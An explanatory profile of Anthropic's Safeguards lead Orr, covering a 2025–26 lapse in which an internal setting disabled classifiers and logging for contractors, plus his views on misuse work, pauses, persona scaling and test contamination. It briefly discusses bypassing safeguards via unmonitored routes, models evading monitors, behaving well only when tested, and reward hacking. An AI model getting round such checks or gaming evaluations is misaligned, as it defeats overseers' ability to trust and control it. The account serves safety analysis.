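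The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted anyone to a dangerous conversation. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of just rating prepared answers.

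Anthropic had relied on its suppliers to vet these people, but many suppliers couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The company acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these suppliers.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-team exercises, leaving 62 others. These numbers are reassuring for a set of 133 million exchanges, but they depend on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous biology, and the review could only find misuse after it had happened.

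The company raised its February 2026 rating of the risk from biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz reported that its main worry was that it might have missed similar mistakes. He agreed, and thought that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there was a good chance they had found a route with no classifier on it. The same Risk Report gave another example, in which a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

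The classifier failure began before Orr joined, but he was head of Safeguards for roughly its last eight months. The failure also means he was probably mistaken when he wrote in his recruiting post that the team's classifiers and probes "run over every Opus conversational turn", since the contractors very likely used Opus too. There is no evidence that he knew about the gap at the time. No source names the team that created the setting or describes any personal role for Orr in the failure, its discovery or its repair.

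## What has Orr said about the risks of AI?

Orr has said little in public about the risks of AI. His known remarks are a quotation in TIME magazine and some comments on the forum LessWrong, and he doesn't seem to have given a long interview or a recorded talk on the subject. He posts there as an ordinary user, so his comments are personal opinions, not Anthropic's policy.

### The cliff road

In March 2026 TIME ran a cover story on Anthropic by Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo. Booth wrote in *Behind my first TIME cover* that he had spent three days at the company's headquarters to find out how it was using Claude to develop Claude's successors. According to *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, an account of the story by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Orr said in it, "We're driving down a cliff road. A mistake will kill you." He added, "Now we're driving at 75 instead of 25."

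A mistake on Orr's road is fatal at either speed, but driving faster makes one more likely because the driver has less time to see a bend and respond. A driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 55 feet in that time at 25 miles an hour and 165 feet at 75, and braking from the higher speed takes about nine times the distance. Orr presumably didn't mean the numbers that literally, but AI developers have a similar problem, since their tests and protections can fall further behind when models improve faster.

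The TIME story also described a case in which Anthropic did delay a release. In February 2025, before Orr joined, a controlled trial suggested that a forthcoming Claude model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of the company's frontier red team, which studies worst-case uses of Claude, spent hours going over the results. They still weren't sure the model was safe, and Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days. If progress became three times faster, a ten-day delay would set a company back as much as a month's delay did before. Companies would then be more tempted to skip such delays, just when they had less room for error.

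Orr didn't explain why the car had sped up. One likely cause is that AI now does much of the work of building AI. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites TIME's report that Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the code Anthropic used to develop future models. In a LessWrong comment about a talk by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Orr summarised Amodei's view that AIs building AIs was the most important thing to watch that year and could lead to "wonders or a great emergency". Orr was "pretty sure" he agreed that it was one of the most important.

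In the words TIME published, Orr didn't say that someone driving too fast along a cliff should slow down, though that is the obvious advice. His comparison also involves only one car, whereas Anthropic has competitors. A few weeks before the TIME story appeared, Anthropic had softened the central commitment of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reported the company's reasoning that one company's safety pledges won't survive if its rivals have no such constraints.

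Anthropic has been clearer than Orr about slowing AI development. In a report quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company wrote that if the world could effectively slow the technology to gain time, "that would likely be a good thing". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company wants AI laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required by rules, to delay it if they see signs of trouble. Orr may well agree with all of this, but he has made no public statement on whether Anthropic should slow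 down, alone or with others.

### Is preventing misuse the best use of a safety researcher?

The longest public discussion of Orr's own work is under his 2025 hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. He wrote there that Safeguards focuses on "present day and near future harms", and that the world was entering a riskier period because more capable and increasingly autonomous models could help malicious people do much more damage.

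One commenter replied that most people who could do the job could do something better, such as work on misalignment. The commenter was comparing how much each kind of work reduces "P(doom)", forum shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The argument concerned misuse through an API, the service through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. It went roughly as follows:

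- Misalignment is a bigger risk than misuse.
- Misuse through an API is much closer to being a solved problem, or at least one with a cheap solution.
- Protections on an API do nothing about models whose weights anyone can download. The commenter thought these were about 6 to 12 months behind the best models.
- They also do nothing about stolen models, and the commenter expected thieves to get hold of powerful models by default.
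- Most of the risk from APIs comes from other companies' models, and Anthropic's protections probably won't spread to them. Work on misalignment might improve safety at several companies.

These factors multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse is 20% of the total risk of catastrophe, that 30% of the misuse risk comes through APIs, and that Anthropic's models account for 25% of that. Perfect protections at Anthropic would then remove 1.5% of the total risk (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25), or less if attackers switched to another company. Perfect protections at every company would remove 6%.

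Orr agreed that alignment was "super important" and said he "100%" endorsed working on it. He defended his own team's work by arguing that good practice spreads between companies through "race-to-the-top dynamics", and said Anthropic's actions had "meaningfully influenced" him when he was at Google DeepMind. When another commenter asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing the research behind its safeguards, which would help other laboratories copy them, Orr replied that it "certainly" planned to.

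In the made-up example, this is an argument for counting some of the gap between 1.5% and 6%. Orr's evidence for it is better than the usual evidence, that other companies have adopted policies resembling Anthropic's. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* points out that similar frameworks don't prove Anthropic caused a race to the top, because companies under the same regulatory pressure might have converged anyway. Orr helped lead safety work at a competitor and says the influence was real, but he didn't say which of Anthropic's actions influenced him or what Google did differently as a result.

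Rivals can also influence Anthropic, as its reasons for softening its policy in 2026 show. Orr's argument is probably stronger for techniques than for promises. A rival can copy a published method for training classifiers fairly cheaply and keep selling its model, but if it copies a promise to stop, it may fall behind its competitors.

Orr's two-sentence reply didn't address the rest of the case, which was that even if every company copied Anthropic, attackers could still use open or stolen models, and misalignment could still be the larger danger. He could have replied that serious misuse could happen soon, as his post suggests, which is a reason for some people to work on it now even if misalignment is worse in the long run. He could also have said that if open models gain a dangerous ability 6 to 12 months after the best closed ones, protections on the closed models give governments and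 hospitals that much longer to prepare.

Another commenter defended Safeguards with an argument Orr hadn't used. This person thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the methods, and the politics of getting protections adopted, might carry over to misalignment. The methods plausibly could, because a company can use much the same tools to watch for a user asking for a weapon and for a model trying to deceive its developer. Catching the model is harder in one respect, since a capable model might learn to avoid the monitor.

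The commenter had no strong view on how much would carry over, but thought it could be about as much as someone would contribute on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, particularly if that person deliberately chose safeguards relevant to misalignment. Even so, the commenter by default advised people worried about misalignment to join Alignment Science or work directly on the problem in some other way. The endorsement is therefore limited, and on this view the value of a job in Safeguards depends heavily on which project the new employee gets.

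### Would a pause let the followers catch up?

In a comment, Orr said he thought companies that publish their models' weights were keeping up with the leading companies largely through distillation, or training on a better model's answers. This partly answers the common objection that a pause in AI development would only help companies that ignored it, because those a few months behind would overtake any leaders that stopped.

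If the leading AI company pauses, a company five months behind that trained its model with its own methods can catch up in about five months by, in Orr's words, "doing the same thing", and then keep going. A company equally far behind that distilled the leader's model can't catch up this way. It can get closer by collecting more of that model's answers, but once the leader stops improving, it has no better model to imitate. So a pause by the leaders would also pause, or at least slow, the companies that imitate them.

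The argument depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. Orr said "quite a lot" but gave no figure. His team acts against people who distil Claude, so he is in a good position to judge, although Anthropic sells Claude and has an obvious reason to think that competitors are copying it. Many followers probably distil and also make progress of their own, in which case they would slow down but not stop.

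Orr himself had doubts about the longer term, because a company that could no longer copy might have to "invest in actually solving the hard problems" and could become a serious competitor as a result. He expected this to take more than a few months but wasn't sure how much more, and thought it would depend on other things, such as access to the best chips. On this account, a short pause is fairly safe for the leaders, but a long one could create the rival they were worried about. Orr didn't say whether he wanted a pause.

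The comment also bears on the argument under his hiring post, though Orr didn't make the connection himself. If open models stay close to the frontier by imitating closed ones, then a company that stops distillation also delays the spread of dangerous abilities to models it can't control. Safeguards would then have some effect on open-weight misuse, which the first commenter had considered out of its reach.

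### A scaling law for persona

Orr's most technical remarks concern the "persona" of a language model. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI behaves. If that is right, being able to measure and adjust those traits would help developers make models safer.

Researchers look for the traits in a model's internal activity, which at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers. Sometimes a trait corresponds to one direction in the space of these numbers, so that shifting them in that direction makes the model more flattering, for example. Researchers hope that a small number of directions describe most of a model's personality. A developer could then monitor those few directions instead of thousands of numbers.

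Commenting on a LessWrong review of this research, which he called "amazing", Orr asked whether the findings would hold for large models. Much of the work uses small ones, presumably because outside researchers can access them. He pointed out that in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text, ideas that work well at small scale often stop working at a larger one. Describing a large model's personality might take far more variables than the few that suffice for a small one, so a developer who kept tracking only those few could miss an important trait.

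Orr wrote, "Basically I want a scaling law for persona." A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models of several sizes, that predicts how some quantity changes as models grow. The best-known ones predict how well a model will guess the next word. For personas, researchers might count the directions they need to describe the personalities of smaller models, fit a curve, and check its prediction on a larger one. Orr thought such a law would be "critical for aligned super intelligence". Developers can't experiment on a superintelligent model before it exists, so to predict its character, they have to extrapolate from weaker models.

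Alex Spies replied that personas might become more coherent in larger models, just as several recent methods for reading a model's internal activity seemed to give much nicer results on big models such as Claude than on smaller open ones. Orr answered that he had no intuitions about personas in particular, but had noticed that "tons" of results from small models fail to carry over, and that this makes much of that research "not very useful for frontier models".

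Some earlier evidence supports Spies's view. Tosato (2024) gave language models of different sizes questions about personality and found that the larger ones, answering as an assistant, scored higher on socially desirable traits and varied less from one answer to the next. When the researchers asked questions in batches, including the earlier conversation unexpectedly made the answers more variable. But the study measured the models' answers, and Orr was asking about the structure inside them. A larger model may simply be better at recognising the desirable answer.

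### Test questions in the training data

If a model has seen a test's questions during training, its score no longer shows what it can do. A model that has memorised the answers to 40 of 200 questions and can solve half of the others will score 60%, although its real ability is 50%. To prevent this, some tests include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, on every page with test material, so that developers can find those pages and leave them out of the training data.

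Discussing Google DeepMind's practice, Orr wrote that his goal was "to explain the GDM position, not to defend it". He agreed with a critic that it would be better to screen out anything containing the canary string, which implies that DeepMind kept at least some pages that contained it. He added that screening would not be enough to prevent contamination. He didn't say why, but people copy test questions without the string, translate them and discuss the answers elsewhere.

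In dangerous capability evaluations, memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer kind of error. Contamination is more worrying in tests of behaviour, because a model that has read about such a test may recognise it and behave well only because it is being tested.

Orr has also commented on reward hacking, a related training problem in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. He noted that many startups now sell AI companies simulated tasks for training models, and that they build most of these tasks one at a time to order. He hoped and assumed that the startups were also working on ways to check the tasks for reward hacking and errors at scale.

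On another occasion, Orr corrected a claim that certain behaviours had appeared mainly in a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. He wrote that the model was an earlier version but wasn't helpful-only, and that such models "aren't in wide use even internally". He cited his safety job at Anthropic as his source. If the behaviours were bad, they are more troubling in a model that wasn't helpful-only, because people expect helpful-only models to misbehave.
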